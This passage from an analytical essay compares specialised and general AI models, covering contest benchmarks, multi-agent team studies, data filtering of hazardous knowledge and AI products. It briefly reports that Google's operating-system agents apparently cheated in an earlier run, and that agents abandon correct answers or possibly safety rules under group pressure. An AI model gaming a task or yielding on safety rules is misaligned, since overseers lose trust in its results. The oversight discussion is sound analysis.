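More computing power accounts for at least some of this. OpenAI used much more of it to train o3 than to train o1, although o3 wrote far fewer programs in the contest. The researchers also tested o3 after the contest, and they report no run that combined it with the hand-built strategy. The comparison therefore shows that enough extra training can replace the engineers' strategy, but not that a strategy adds nothing to a good model. *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (Samadi, Ficek and colleagues, 2025)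 describes how a similar method of grouping and ranking brought gpt-oss-120b, a general model that anyone can download, to gold-medal level on the 2025 problems.

A specialised system did better still in 2026. Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues fine-tuned NVIDIA's general Nemotron-3-Ultra model on worked solutions to contest problems (*Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, 2026). They ran it unofficially during that year's Olympiad, under the contestants' time and submission limits. It scored 535.4 out of 600, while the best human scored 498.27. The researchers say no AI had beaten the top contestant at this Olympiad before.

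It is less clear that this result was due to the specialised model. That model was trained on worked solutions written by a general model, GLM-5.2, which scored higher with a single try at each of the 2025 problems (66.0% against 59.4%). The live system compensated by writing up to 1,800 programs per problem over five rounds, using the scores from each round to improve the next. To fit more tries into the time, the researchers compressed the model, which cut its single-try score to 52.8% but made it 3.7 times as fast. At its peak the system used 760 of NVIDIA's advanced GB300 chips. GLM-5.2 might have done as well with the same procedure and hardware, but Ficek and colleagues report no such run on the 2026 problems.

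In July of the same year, an OpenAI system built on a general model comparable to GPT-5.6 beat all the human finalists at the AtCoder World Tour Finals, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest*. It solved all five problems and scored 8,300 points, against 4,300 for the runner-up. OpenAI, which sponsored the event, says it doesn't train its systems for particular contests. Nobody has published a comparison of that system and NVIDIA's on the same problems, so it's still unclear whether specialised or general models are better at contest programming.

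NVIDIA's smaller model is stronger evidence for specialisation because the gain is in cost. Nemotron-3-Nano activates only 3 billion parameters for each token. Fine-tuning and further training on contest problems raised its single-try score on the 2025 Olympiad from 21.7% to 48.5%. The general Nemotron-3-Ultra, which activates 55 billion, scored 45.5%. The specialised Nano scored slightly lower than Ultra on two other programming tests, but it performed about as well with roughly an eighteenth of the active parameters.

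### Mathematical Olympiads

Google DeepMind has tried both approaches on the International Mathematical Olympiad, where six problems are worth seven points each. In 2024 it used two specialised systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2. They solved four problems for 28 points, one point short of a gold medal (Google DeepMind, *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems*, 2024). People first had to translate the problems into a formal language, and some solutions took up to three days. In 2025 a version of the general model Gemini Deep Think scored 35 points. It read the problems in plain English and finished within the contestants' 4.5-hour sessions (Luong and Lockhart, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, 2025).

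The specialist lost its lead within a year to a more convenient system, but the two systems were less different than they seem. For the 2025 contest, Google trained Gemini further on proofs and other long chains of reasoning, and gave it a collection of good solutions and some hints on tackling Olympiad problems. The 2024 system also relied on general AI. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how a Gemini-based model translated about a million problems into formal ones for AlphaProof to practise on. During the 2024 contest, another Gemini model proposed hundreds of possible answers, and AlphaProof threw out the wrong ones and proved the right ones.

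The amounts of computing are hard to compare because Google has published figures only for AlphaProof. Its main training took about 80,000 TPU-days, which is 4,000 of Google's AI chips running for 20 days, and it then practised for two or three days on variants of each contest problem that it solved. Its network was small, with 3 billion parameters. Deep Think met a time limit, but it explores many lines of thought at once, so the limit doesn't show how many chips it used. Gemini may well have used more computing in total, but Google would have used most of that anyway because it also sells Gemini for other uses.

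Scores from different years also depend on how hard the problems were. Epoch AI, a research group, rated two of the problems that AI solved in 2025 as straightforward and the one it failed as very hard. A seven-point gap is a single problem, so it would be rash to conclude much from its size.

By 2026 general models were solving Olympiad problems cheaply. Cline, which makes AI coding software, tried several on that year's problems. GPT-5.6 Sol got full marks for $3.23, Claude Fable 5 scored 41 for $17.20, and DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 30 for 12 cents. Cline kept each model's best result from several attempts, left the failed attempts out of the price and had an AI grade the answers, so an ordinary user would pay more and get somewhat worse results. Even if the true cost were 20 times as high, it would be hard to justify building a specialised system for these problems.

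A general model can also reuse what it learns. Two months after the mathematics result, a version of Deep Think reached gold-medal level at the world finals of a university programming contest. Lin and Cheng (2025) write in *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals* that this built directly on the earlier work. A computer checks every step of AlphaProof's proofs, which remains an advantage over a model that writes in plain English. A buyer who needs certainty might pay for that, although a general model can learn to write formal proofs too.

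### Proteins, driving and fixed tasks

Specialised models have kept their lead longest on tasks that least resemble text. AlphaFold 2 won the 2020 round of a contest to predict protein shapes that laboratories have measured but not yet published, with a median score of 92.4 out of 100. Its designers built facts about geometry and protein evolution into the network, which learned from structures that biologists spent decades collecting. Its serious rivals have been other protein models. A general assistant can run one of these models as a tool, so the makers of general models have little reason to compete.

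Driving is harder to judge because the companies that run driverless cars don't publish road tests of chatbots. A driverless car needs answers within a fraction of a second from a computer that fits inside it, which favours a compact system. In *EMMA* (2024), researchers at the driverless taxi company Waymo adapted the general model Gemini to turn camera images into driving plans. Training it on several driving tasks together improved its performance on all of them. But the system could take in only a few images at a time, used neither radar nor laser sensors, and needed a lot of computing power.

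For text, the main advantage of small models is that they need less computing. In *What is the Role of Small Models in the LLM Era*, Chen and Varoquaux (2024) conclude from a wide survey that large models are more accurate overall, but that small ones fine-tuned on a field's data can beat them on specific tasks with much less computing. Most of the small models in their survey have under a billion parameters. Their conclusion supports the argument for small language models in routine work, as long as the task stays fixed and there are enough examples to train on.

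### What it costs to leave abilities out

All these tests measure whether specialising makes an AI better or cheaper at its job. For safety, what a developer gives up by leaving out a dangerous ability matters just as much. If the loss is small, companies could make their general models safer without making them narrow.

The Next Web reported in October 2026 that Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, had removed material on cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a general model released that month. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, which means it failed about twice as often. Its predecessor had scored only 33%, so the filtered model was still far better at hacking. Much of the skill presumably comes from being good at programming, which no company wants to remove.

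The 9.5-point drop measures how much of the unwanted ability the filtering removed, but not its effect on useful skills. For that, one would want scores in ordinary programming with and without the filter. The filtering can't have harmed the model very badly, because in early December it led the models with public weights on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, as Sebastian Raschka noted in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). Some customers will still miss what Moonshot took out, because people who defend computer systems use the same knowledge as people who attack them.

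Hazardous biology seems easier to separate. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data without text relevant to biological weapons. The filtered models knew much less about the subject, and the researchers saw no decline in unrelated abilities. The gap largely survived further training on 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been removed, whereas safeguards added after training failed far sooner.

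These models were small by current standards, and a larger one might work out more of the missing knowledge from ordinary biology. The filtered models could also use dangerous information when someone put it in the prompt, so a model with internet access might look up what it never learned, as Wang warned about the driving AI.

Filtering produces a general model that lacks a few abilities, rather than the specialised systems that Wang expects. A company can drop abilities that most customers never use at little cost, because it keeps nearly all of the breadth that it sells. A market could therefore become safer while still selling only general models. But filtering still costs something, and a low cost alone gives a company no reason to filter when the benefit goes to others.

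### Results by type of task

| Type of task | Better quality | Lower cost | How long the specialist led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning about financial reports | General | Not reported | Hardly at all; GPT-4 came out in the same month as BloombergGPT |
| Labelling financial text | Single-task model for headlines and names; close to a tie for mood | Probably single-task model | Still ahead in mid-2023 |
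| Medical exams | General | General in model calls; prices unknown | About six months |
| Doctors' questions at work | Disputed | Not reported | OpenEvidence ahead in June 2026; other tests disagree |
| Matching medical terms | Single-task model | Probably single-task model | Still ahead in November 2026 |
| Programming contests | Unsettled; no shared test in 2026 | Small specialist | About five months for o1-ioi |
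| Olympiad mathematics | General | General by 2026 | One year |
| Protein structure | Specialist | Specialist | Since 2020 |
| Driving | Specialist in practice; no direct test | Specialist | No general rival on the road |

General models have tended to win where the questions vary and answering them takes reasoning, and specialised models where the form of the task never changes or the data are not language. Leads gained by training a language model for a whole field, or by clever strategies for using one, mostly lasted a year or less. Some ended in less than the ten months that the firm in the earlier worked example needed to recover its costs.

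Benchmark scores can't show whether specialised or general models will win the market. They measure one task at a time, and an employer with 40 kinds of task may prefer one adequate general model to 40 excellent specialised models from 40 suppliers. But benchmarks usually count every error equally, and an insurer might accept a lower average score from a system that never invents a policy number. Scores also leave out the cost of switching, the privacy of a firm's data and who pays when the AI is wrong. Once several systems are good enough for a job, a higher score may not attract more customers. Wang expects specialised AI to do best in that situation.

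## Tests of dividing work among several AIs

Wang's forecast covers both which models companies use and how they organise them. A specialised model might be excellent at its own step while the assembly line as a whole does the job badly. Researchers can test the effect of organisation separately by giving the same jobs to a single agent and to a team of agents.

Engineers can build a team from copies of one general model with different instructions, so that one copy acts as the programmer and another as the tester. They can also use a different model for each step. In either case, a lead agent can split up the job, direct the others and combine their results. Only a line of different specialised models is an assembly line in Wang's sense, because copies of a general model are still general when they play specialised roles.

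The main experiments so far have used general models in every role. They therefore show when dividing work is worthwhile, but provide much less evidence about whether specialised models would do the work better.

### One agent or a team

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested nine general models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six kinds of task. The models worked alone or in one of four kinds of team. In an independent team, the agents worked separately and software joined their answers. In a centralised team, a lead agent assigned the work and checked the results. In a decentralised team, the agents debated with one another. A hybrid team had a lead agent but also let the other agents talk directly to one another. Every arrangement had the same prompts, tools and computing limit.

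| Task | Single agent's score | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9.2% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +5.6% | −11% |
| Running a computer by typed commands | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Repairing software | 52.2% | −2.1% | −14.9% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% | −70.0% |

The last two columns show the change relative to the single agent's score. The change averaged −0.3% over all tasks and teams, but it varied very widely.

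Financial analysis suits a team because its parts don't depend on one another. One agent can follow the news while another reads company filings and a third looks at operations. Minecraft tasks don't divide as well. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved six blocks into place and crafted the wall. A centralised team had one agent research the recipe, another check the inventory and a third do the crafting. The look-up took no time and every agent could already see the inventory, so two of the three had nothing useful to do, and their messages used up the computing budget.

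The steps in making a pin also have to happen in order, but Smith's workers could each work on a different pin at the same time. AI doesn't need an assembly line to work in parallel, because a company can run a thousand copies of a general agent and have each do whole jobs.

Teams tended to help only where a single agent succeeded less than about 45% of the time. When Kim and colleagues added the software and command-line tests in 2026, 15 of the 16 combinations of model and test fitted this rule. The rule is a rough guide at best, since decentralised teams did slightly better than single agents at office tasks, where single agents already scored 63%. If it holds, a team adds less to any given job as models improve, and the strongest models in the study, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are now more than a year old. But companies will also try harder jobs with better models, and teams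 may help with those.

Across all the tasks, decentralised teams scored 47.7% on average, single agents 46.6% and centralised teams 46.3%. But both kinds of team took more than three times as many turns as single agents. The number of turns rose faster than the size of the team, roughly as 2.72(n + 0.5)^1.724 for n agents. By this formula, three agents need about 24 turns and six need about 69.

The best team size varied. Teams of Gemini 2.0 Flash performed best with seven agents, while centralised teams of the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro gained little beyond five. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that agents building web applications each used the fewest tokens in teams of about eight. Larger teams used more tokens, both in total and per agent. These results fit Becker and Murphy's account of coordination costs, although neither study tested teams of specialised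 models.

Kim and colleagues mixed stronger and weaker models in 13 teams doing web research. Centralised mixed teams scored 12.6 percentage points less on average than teams of only strong models. Decentralised mixed teams scored two points more, mostly because of their stronger members. The models differed in general ability rather than field, and the researchers list teams of field-specific models as future work. A real test of Wang's idea would compare a line of specialists with one general agent on the same jobs and at the same cost.

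Google DeepMind's entry in the 2024 Mathematical Olympiad was closer to Wang's design because it combined a general model with two specialised systems. But a version of Gemini outscored that entry a year later.

### What the extra computing buys

Anthropic reported a larger gain than any in Kim and colleagues' average results, but didn't hold the amount of computing equal. In Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025), a lead agent using Claude Opus 4 plans a search, and helpers using the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 research different parts at the same time. On the company's own research test, this team beat a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2%. When asked for all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, the team divided up the list and found them, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed.

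Teams used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and single agents about four times as many, so a team used nearly four times as many tokens as a single agent. If the same ratio held in the research test, the team used about twice as many tokens per unit of performance as the single agent, although Sonnet's tokens were cheaper than Opus's. Anthropic says teams work mainly because they help to use enough tokens on a problem. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance.

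So the gain came largely from doing more work in parallel. That helps a customer with a valuable question, but it isn't the saving that Wang expects from specialisation. Anthropic also warned that most programming offered less scope for parallel work, and that agents were not yet good at coordinating in real time.

The early system also divided work badly. It sometimes created 50 helpers for a simple question. When the lead agent gave a vague instruction to research the semiconductor shortage, one helper studied the car industry's 2021 chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on supply chains in 2025. Engineers fixed much of this by having the lead agent give each helper a goal, an output format, suggested sources and clear boundaries. A person or an AI had to understand the whole job well enough to write those instructions, as Ngo had argued about Drexler's services.

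Anthropic put the stronger model in charge, but Kim and colleagues found that teams with strong helpers did better than teams with a strong leader in all three families of models they tested. Companies may still prefer cheap helpers, because helpers do most of the reading and writing.

### How teams fail

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, studied seven popular software frameworks for building agent teams. They identified 14 kinds of failure from 150 records of team runs, and human annotators largely agreed on how to apply these categories. The published version of the paper extends this to more than 1,600 records.

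Some of the failures come from the system's design, such as when an agent repeats a finished step or loses track of the conversation. Others come from poor cooperation, such as when one agent ignores what another has told it. The rest come from missing or incorrect checks of the result.

Cemri and colleagues call the structure of MetaGPT, one of the seven frameworks, an assembly line. MetaGPT imitates a software company, but its agents are normally one general model following different instructions, so its failures are better evidence about hand-offs than about specialised models. Checks often overlook whether the work does what it is meant to do. A reviewer agent might confirm that a chess program runs without noticing that it allows illegal moves. In ChatDev, a framework similar to MetaGPT, adding a check on whether the program met the user's overall goal raised the success rate by 15.6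 percentage points.

A catalogue of team failures can't show how many of them a single agent would have avoided, because a lone agent can also repeat itself or misread its instructions. The study also used models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3, which are far behind today's. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) compared the catalogue with failures that developers had reported on the code-sharing site GitHub, and found that 63% of those failures had no counterpart in it. The older catalogue was still better at distinguishing coordination problems.

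Some failures seem to come from agents working together. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,211 failed runs in which agents discussed a problem over several rounds, on tasks that included medical questions, programming and finance. Many of the failures appeared only after the agents had seen one another's answers, when they agreed too early or talked a correct minority out of its answer. Most of the runs failed because the agents didn't recover from a mistake or because of how the group settled on an answer, rather than because of a bad first attempt alone.

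### Errors along a five-step line

Suppose an assembly line has five steps, each of which succeeds 95% of the time, and one failure ruins the job. If failures are independent, the line finishes

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.774,

or about 77% of its jobs. Now add a checker that catches half of the errors at each step and sends them back, and assume that every repair succeeds. Of the 5% of jobs that fail at a step, 2.5% come back repaired, so each step now succeeds 97.5% of the time. The line as a whole finishes 0.975⁵, or about 88%.

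| Errors the checker catches | Jobs finished with 5 steps | Jobs finished with 18 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 40% |
| Half | 88% | 63% |
| 80% | 95% | 83% |

The same calculation applies to one general agent that carries out all five steps with the same reliability. An assembly line does worse only if the hand-offs add errors. If each of the four hand-offs garbles 1% of jobs, the unchecked line finishes about 74% of them instead of 77%. Specialists could make up the difference by succeeding at each step 95.8% of the time instead of 95%, so a modest advantage in skill could outweigh a fair number of bad hand-offs. Such a line might do very well on fixed tasks like those where small single-task models beat GPT-4.

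The checker is the weak point. If it is a copy of the model that did the work, it may have the same blind spots and approve the errors that most need catching. A different model might catch more of them, which is a reason to mix models even when one model is the best at every task.

*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) gives some idea of how much checking matters. It applied Cemri and colleagues' catalogue to agents that carry out investigations. With Gemini 3 Flash, mistaken checks turned up in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones, and the gap was also wide for the other two models. Repeated steps were common in both failed runs (71%) and successful ones (59%). These are correlations, and harder jobs may produce both more mistaken checks and more failures.

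Errors can also make the next agent overconfident. In one case in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), agents working in sequence had to estimate a probability, and the later ones gave a confident figure without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence. Such errors are harder to catch than a badly made pin, which a factory inspector can measure, because a well-written summary looks much the same whether or not evidence supports it.

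### Ten thousand agents

The most impressive achievement of an agent team so far is a solution to the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how a group of about 10,000 agents proved that the equations can break down, with speeds growing without limit even though the fluid starts at rest and the force on it is smooth. The group completed the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started.

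All the agents ran on one general model that OpenAI hadn't released. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* also reported that they shared a single unreleased model. A second general model, GPT-6 Astra, then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI's account mentions no specialised mathematical models.

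People did some of the organising. Staff asked some groups to prove that the equations always have well-behaved solutions and others to prove that they don't. After about 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity in roughly 50 hours, the staff moved agents over from other problems and showed them the solution. They also used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to collect the best ideas from each group and pass them on to the others.

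The agents sent 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens. On average, each agent sent roughly 270 messages, or one every 20 minutes, and produced about 48,000 tokens per message. They seem to have spent most of their effort working alone, which may be how such a large team avoided being overwhelmed by messages. The programmer Simon Willison calculated that the output for all the problems OpenAI tried, about 300 billion tokens, would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices. At the same rate, the Navier–Stokes part would cost $6.5 million.

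OpenAI didn't report a comparison with a smaller team, or with one agent given the same number of tokens, so we can't tell how much of the result came from teamwork and how much from a very capable model using a lot of computing power. The result does show that a company can divide an extremely hard job among thousands of agents without training any of them as specialists.

### An operating system from 93 agents

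In May 2026, Google announced that its agents had written a computer operating system from scratch, working from a single prompt. The run used 93 helper agents and 15,314 calls to a model, and the finished system could run the game *Doom*. According to mcp.directory's *How 93 Agents Built an OS in 12 Hours* (2026), Google gave the agents seven roles, including a manager that divided up the requests. Agents in three of the roles only planned or checked work and wrote no code. Every agent ran on the same general model, Gemini 3.5 Flash.

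In *Did Google's AI agents really build an operating system for $916?*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues pointed out that the single prompt ran to many thousands of lines, and that Google hadn't explained how many attempts it took to write or defined what would count as human help. In an earlier run the agents appeared to cheat, and Google's team added safeguards and started again. Students often write simple operating systems as coursework, so the agents could have copied from plenty of public code. Google reported no check for copying and didn't release the prompt, the code or the logs. Rabanser and colleagues credited Google for publishing the cost, and accepted that the run added to the evidence that agents can work on some long tasks with little or no help.

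Google's later results are easier to check. Its agent teams solved seven open problems in mathematics and computer science, one of them with a proof verified in Lean. Google also says that widely used software libraries have adopted some of the agents' improvements. These results remove some of the doubt about whether agent teams can do original work, but they aren't evidence about specialised models.

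The Next Web (2026) described Google's plans as a "hierarchy of specialists", in which a larger Gemini model would plan and Flash would carry out the work. This arrangement divides the work by model size and price. Both models are general, and either could attempt the other's job. The same is true of Anthropic's research system.

### A team under one leader

Wang conceded that a team of experts who all obey a leader AI is essentially no different from a single superintelligence. This seems right about the team's power. Suppose only the team's finance AI can spend money. If it pays for whatever the leader orders, the leader can in effect spend money too. Wang's ceilings then limit each AI but not the team as a whole.

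A team of copies is even more like a single system. OpenAI's staff moved their agents onto a further-trained version of the model in the middle of the run, so one change altered every agent. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) recommends testing any agent again after an update, and warns that a team can fail in ways that its members don't. Copies also share faults, so if one would obey a harmful order, the rest probably would too, whereas a line of models from different makers might include one that refused.

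There are still practical differences between a team and a single model. Agents usually pass work to each other in words, so a company can record their messages. It can also cut off one agent without stopping the others. But at ten seconds a message, a person would need 7,500 hours, or nearly four years of full-time work, to read what the Navier–Stokes team wrote in 88 hours. Any close supervision of such a team therefore has to rely on other AIs. OpenAI says that it monitored and isolated the agents throughout.

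A company could also use a team of AIs without a leader. In Kim and colleagues' tests, decentralised teams scored slightly higher on average than centralised ones, so companies have no clear quality reason to avoid this. Teams whose agents worked independently scored much lower, at 37.0%, which suggests that agents need some way to correct one another but not necessarily a leader.

Removing the leader doesn't make the agents independent, though. All the agents in those tests were working towards the same goal, and Pitre and colleagues found that agents often gave up correct answers when the majority disagreed. An agent that gives way so easily on a medical question may also give way on a safety rule. Wang wants each AI to be able to refuse a task, which is harder than voicing a different opinion.

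Team members might have more reason to refuse if they worked for different people. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studies teams whose agents have separate owners and private information, as the agents in a patchwork AGI probably would. Such teams avoid some of the failures in Cemri and colleagues' catalogue but have new ones, because an agent can be loyal to its own owner and let down another agent's owner. The agents' independence makes such a team safer than a single superintelligence but also harder to use. Customers will usually prefer a team that follows one set of instructions.

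Ruan (2026), in *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract*, proposes building independence into the structure. Some agents would write the plan and its rules, others would carry it out, and a third group would check the work before anyone could release it or take an irreversible step. This resembles Wang's use of hand-offs as checks. Ruan works for the NetX Foundation, which is developing a blockchain system for this purpose. The paper illustrates the idea with a design for cross-border payments rather than a trial. A proper trial would have a leader order one member to break its rules, then record how often the member refused and whether the leader found another agent to do the job.

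## What companies build and customers buy

Most of the agent teams in those experiments ran on general models, and the leading AI companies mostly sell general models too. Their product ranges can look specialised because they include many models with different names, prices and conditions of use.

### Sizes, prices and permissions

Anthropic's range runs from the smaller Haiku and Sonnet models through Opus to its most capable models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. According to TechRadar's *‘It feels like working with another staff-level engineer’*, Anthropic recommends Opus 5.5 for daily use and Fable 5.2 for ambitious technical work. The company also suggests that customers start a job with Opus and bring in Fable as an "advisor" on the harder parts. The models differ in how hard a problem they can handle, not in the subjects they cover, so a law firm and a chemistry laboratory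 would get the same advice.

Price is no better as a sign of specialisation. Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Customers can pay twice as much to run the same model up to 2.5 times as fast. Prices per token can also mislead a buyer about the cost of a job. Anthropic says Fable does better than Opus on almost every benchmark task and costs much less in tokens per task. If that also holds for ordinary work, some buyers would save money by paying for more intelligence, which Wang's argument about wasted ability doesn't allow for.

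Anthropic's Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards in security and biology, so Anthropic lets anyone use it, while organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. Although Mythos is offered to specialists, it is still a general model, and a biologist with access could also ask it to draft a contract.

When Anthropic released the first pair in June 2026, its safeguards passed Fable's questions on some topics, including biology, to its next most capable model, the general-purpose Claude Opus 4.8. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and some of the questions were harmless, according to *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). An assembly line would instead send a biology question to a model that was especially good at biology.

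Fable is a restricted AI of the kind Wang wants, but Anthropic restricted it to prevent misuse, not for the reason Wang gives. Customers pay the same price for Fable as for Mythos, so the limits don't save them money. Anthropic can lift the limits for a customer without training a new model. In June, only a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers could use Mythos. By November, Anthropic was taking applications through two broader programmes.

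### Agents for shopping, work and research

In September 2026, OpenAI and Meta each launched a general-purpose personal agent. OpenAI's agents, called Dots, can look for a flat, find a cheaper internet deal, help fix a software bug or collect budgets for a finance team, according to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*. A Dot can use more than 10,000 plugins, and it has its own cloud computer for websites without a plugin. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes Muse as an agent that proactively helps people meet their goals.

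More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up Muse accounts in its first month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse* reports that shopping is the most common use, at an average of $200 per purchase. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said Muse costs much more to run than the company's other services. Meta's apps bring in several hundred dollars a year per American user, and he expects Muse to bring in more. Meta plans to charge businesses a fee on purchases and to sell subscriptions to heavy users.

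By Wang's reasoning, Meta could save money with an agent that only shops, but the saving may be small next to the fees. If Meta took a hypothetical 2% of a $200 purchase, it would earn $4, enough to pay for 40 tasks at the ten cents each that the general model cost in the worked example. A general agent may also be better at shopping. If it manages someone's diary, it can check when that person will be at home for a delivery, while a separate shopping agent would have to ask.

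These agents do have some limits. A Dot can fill in payment details and check out, but its owner has to approve every purchase, and the payment system hides the card number from it. This is close to Wang's suggestion of a payment account with a spending limit. OpenAI has a commercial reason to provide these limits, because few people would hand their money to an agent that might waste it, but customers have less reason to demand limits that protect strangers.

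Other limits are loosening. OpenAI says it has made Dots less likely to ask for permission their owners have already given. It is also preparing to give Dots their own email addresses and let them help in meetings. Gwern predicted this kind of pressure to loosen limits.

OpenAI also wants to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company has already reached an earlier goal, a "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Although the automated researcher would do one profession's work, it would need a broad range of skills, including programming, mathematics, experimental design and writing. OpenAI wants it to advance deep learning, the method behind the company's general models. It could also make specialists cheaper to build, much as Drexler's development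 services would. People at OpenAI still set the research priorities and decide which systems to release.

### Three trillion dollars of commitments

Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle have committed more than $3 trillion to future spending on data centres, equipment and energy, according to a Bloomberg count reported in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (Stanciuc, 2026). Alphabet accounts for more than $1 trillion, nearly eight times its commitments a year earlier, and Meta for more than $800 billion. About $1.3 trillion of the total is for future leases, some lasting 30 years, and about $1.9 trillion is for other orders. The companies report their commitments differently, and some of the money isn't for data centres.

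The investment bank Morgan Stanley also estimated that seven companies have about $3 trillion in commitments that don't appear on their balance sheets, according to Axios' *Why Big Tech's AI spending is bigger than you think* (2026). Roughly another $770 billion of debt and leases does appear there. The two $3 trillion estimates overlap, so adding them would count some commitments twice.

A data centre can run a thousand small specialised models as readily as one large general one, so these sums are not necessarily a bet on general AI. Meta's finance chief said the company's investment supports its core business as well as newer AI projects. That business is advertising, and much of the AI behind it does narrow jobs, such as predicting which advertisement someone will click on.

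The spending does affect what the companies will want to sell. It has pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning more cash leaves each business than comes in. The companies need customers to use a lot of computing, and a customer who replaces a large model with a small one uses less, unless the lower price leads them to use AI far more. The research firm Gartner has warned that much of the investment may never pay off. Surplus data centres would probably make computing cheaper for both general and specialised models.

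### What customers use

OpenAI says 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT every week and more than 100 million pay for it (iAfrica, *OpenAI Opens Its Dots AI Agent to ChatGPT Plus Subscribers*). A 2025 study by Aaron Chatterji and other economists, several of them at OpenAI, found that practical advice, looking for information and writing made up nearly 80% of conversations on the consumer version of ChatGPT, while programming made up only about 4% of messages. These uses are too varied for any narrow model to serve them all.

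It is harder to find out what businesses use. The US Census Bureau's main question about AI is whether a business uses it, so a bank with a fraud detector counts the same as one that gives every employee a chatbot.

Investors publish more detailed figures, but they have money at stake. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, surveyed 600 US technology managers in 2024 and reported that only 9% of the models their companies used were fine-tuned. In 2025 it estimated that open models, which anyone can download, made up 11% of large companies' model use, down from 19% a year earlier.

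The figures are quite different at OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to hundreds of models. OpenRouter and its investor Andreessen Horowitz found that open models handled about a third of the service's traffic in late 2025. Developers who use such a service are probably more interested in comparing prices than a large company with a single supplier is. But open models aren't necessarily small or specialised. Open models with fewer than 15 billion parameters were losing share to larger ones, although NVIDIA's researchers had expected small models to take over most of an agent's work.

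All these surveys probably undercount specialised AI. A spam filter or a headline sorter that a company runs on its own computers produces no bill from an AI company and no traffic on OpenRouter. Such models may well outnumber general ones, even if customers spend much more on general ones.

Automatic routing, in which software picks a model for each request, could in principle lead customers to use specialised models without noticing. When OpenAI introduced it in ChatGPT in August 2025, the software chose between a fast general model and a slower one that reasoned for longer. Dots, OpenAI's personal agents, also choose which models to use, the head of the project told Engadget (*OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users*). OpenAI says that a "family of models" powers Dots, but doesn't say whether any of those models specialise in a subject.

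People made these choices when few binding rules limited how companies could design AI, so the figures can't show what people would buy under stricter rules. Prices are also unsettled. Large companies can try Dots at no extra charge until 13 January 2027, so their use before then will reveal little about what they would pay.

### A legal, a medical and a coding company

Harvey, which sells AI to law firms, began with a specialised model. It worked with OpenAI to train a version of GPT-4 on the equivalent of 10 billion tokens of American case law. In 2024 OpenAI reported that 97% of the time, lawyers preferred this model's answers to those of ordinary GPT-4. By May 2025, seven general models had beaten Harvey's original system on the company's own legal test, and that month Harvey announced that it would also use general models from Anthropic and Google. Harvey still specialises in law, but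 its product now depends more on legal databases, software for lawyers' routine work and choosing the right model for each task.

Hippocratic AI, which makes AI that talks to patients by phone, built something much closer to Wang's assembly line. In its Polaris system, announced in 2024, one language model holds the conversation while others check matters such as medication and test results. The company reported that in its own test these specialists beat GPT-4, now an old model, at their assigned tasks. A hospital has good reason to pay for such checks, since it may be liable if the AI recommends a dangerous dose. The specialists are still language models with billions of parameters, so they probably contain a good deal of knowledge beyond their assigned subjects.

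The coding company Cursor moved in the opposite direction from Harvey. Its software first relied largely on general models from OpenAI and Anthropic, with small models of its own for jobs such as predicting a programmer's next edit. In October 2025 it released Composer, its own model for programming, which it said was four times as fast as similarly capable models. In March 2026 the company acknowledged that it had built the second version of Composer on Kimi K2.5, an open general model from Moonshot. Cursor's Lee Robinson said that the base accounted for only about a quarter of the computing used to make the finished model.

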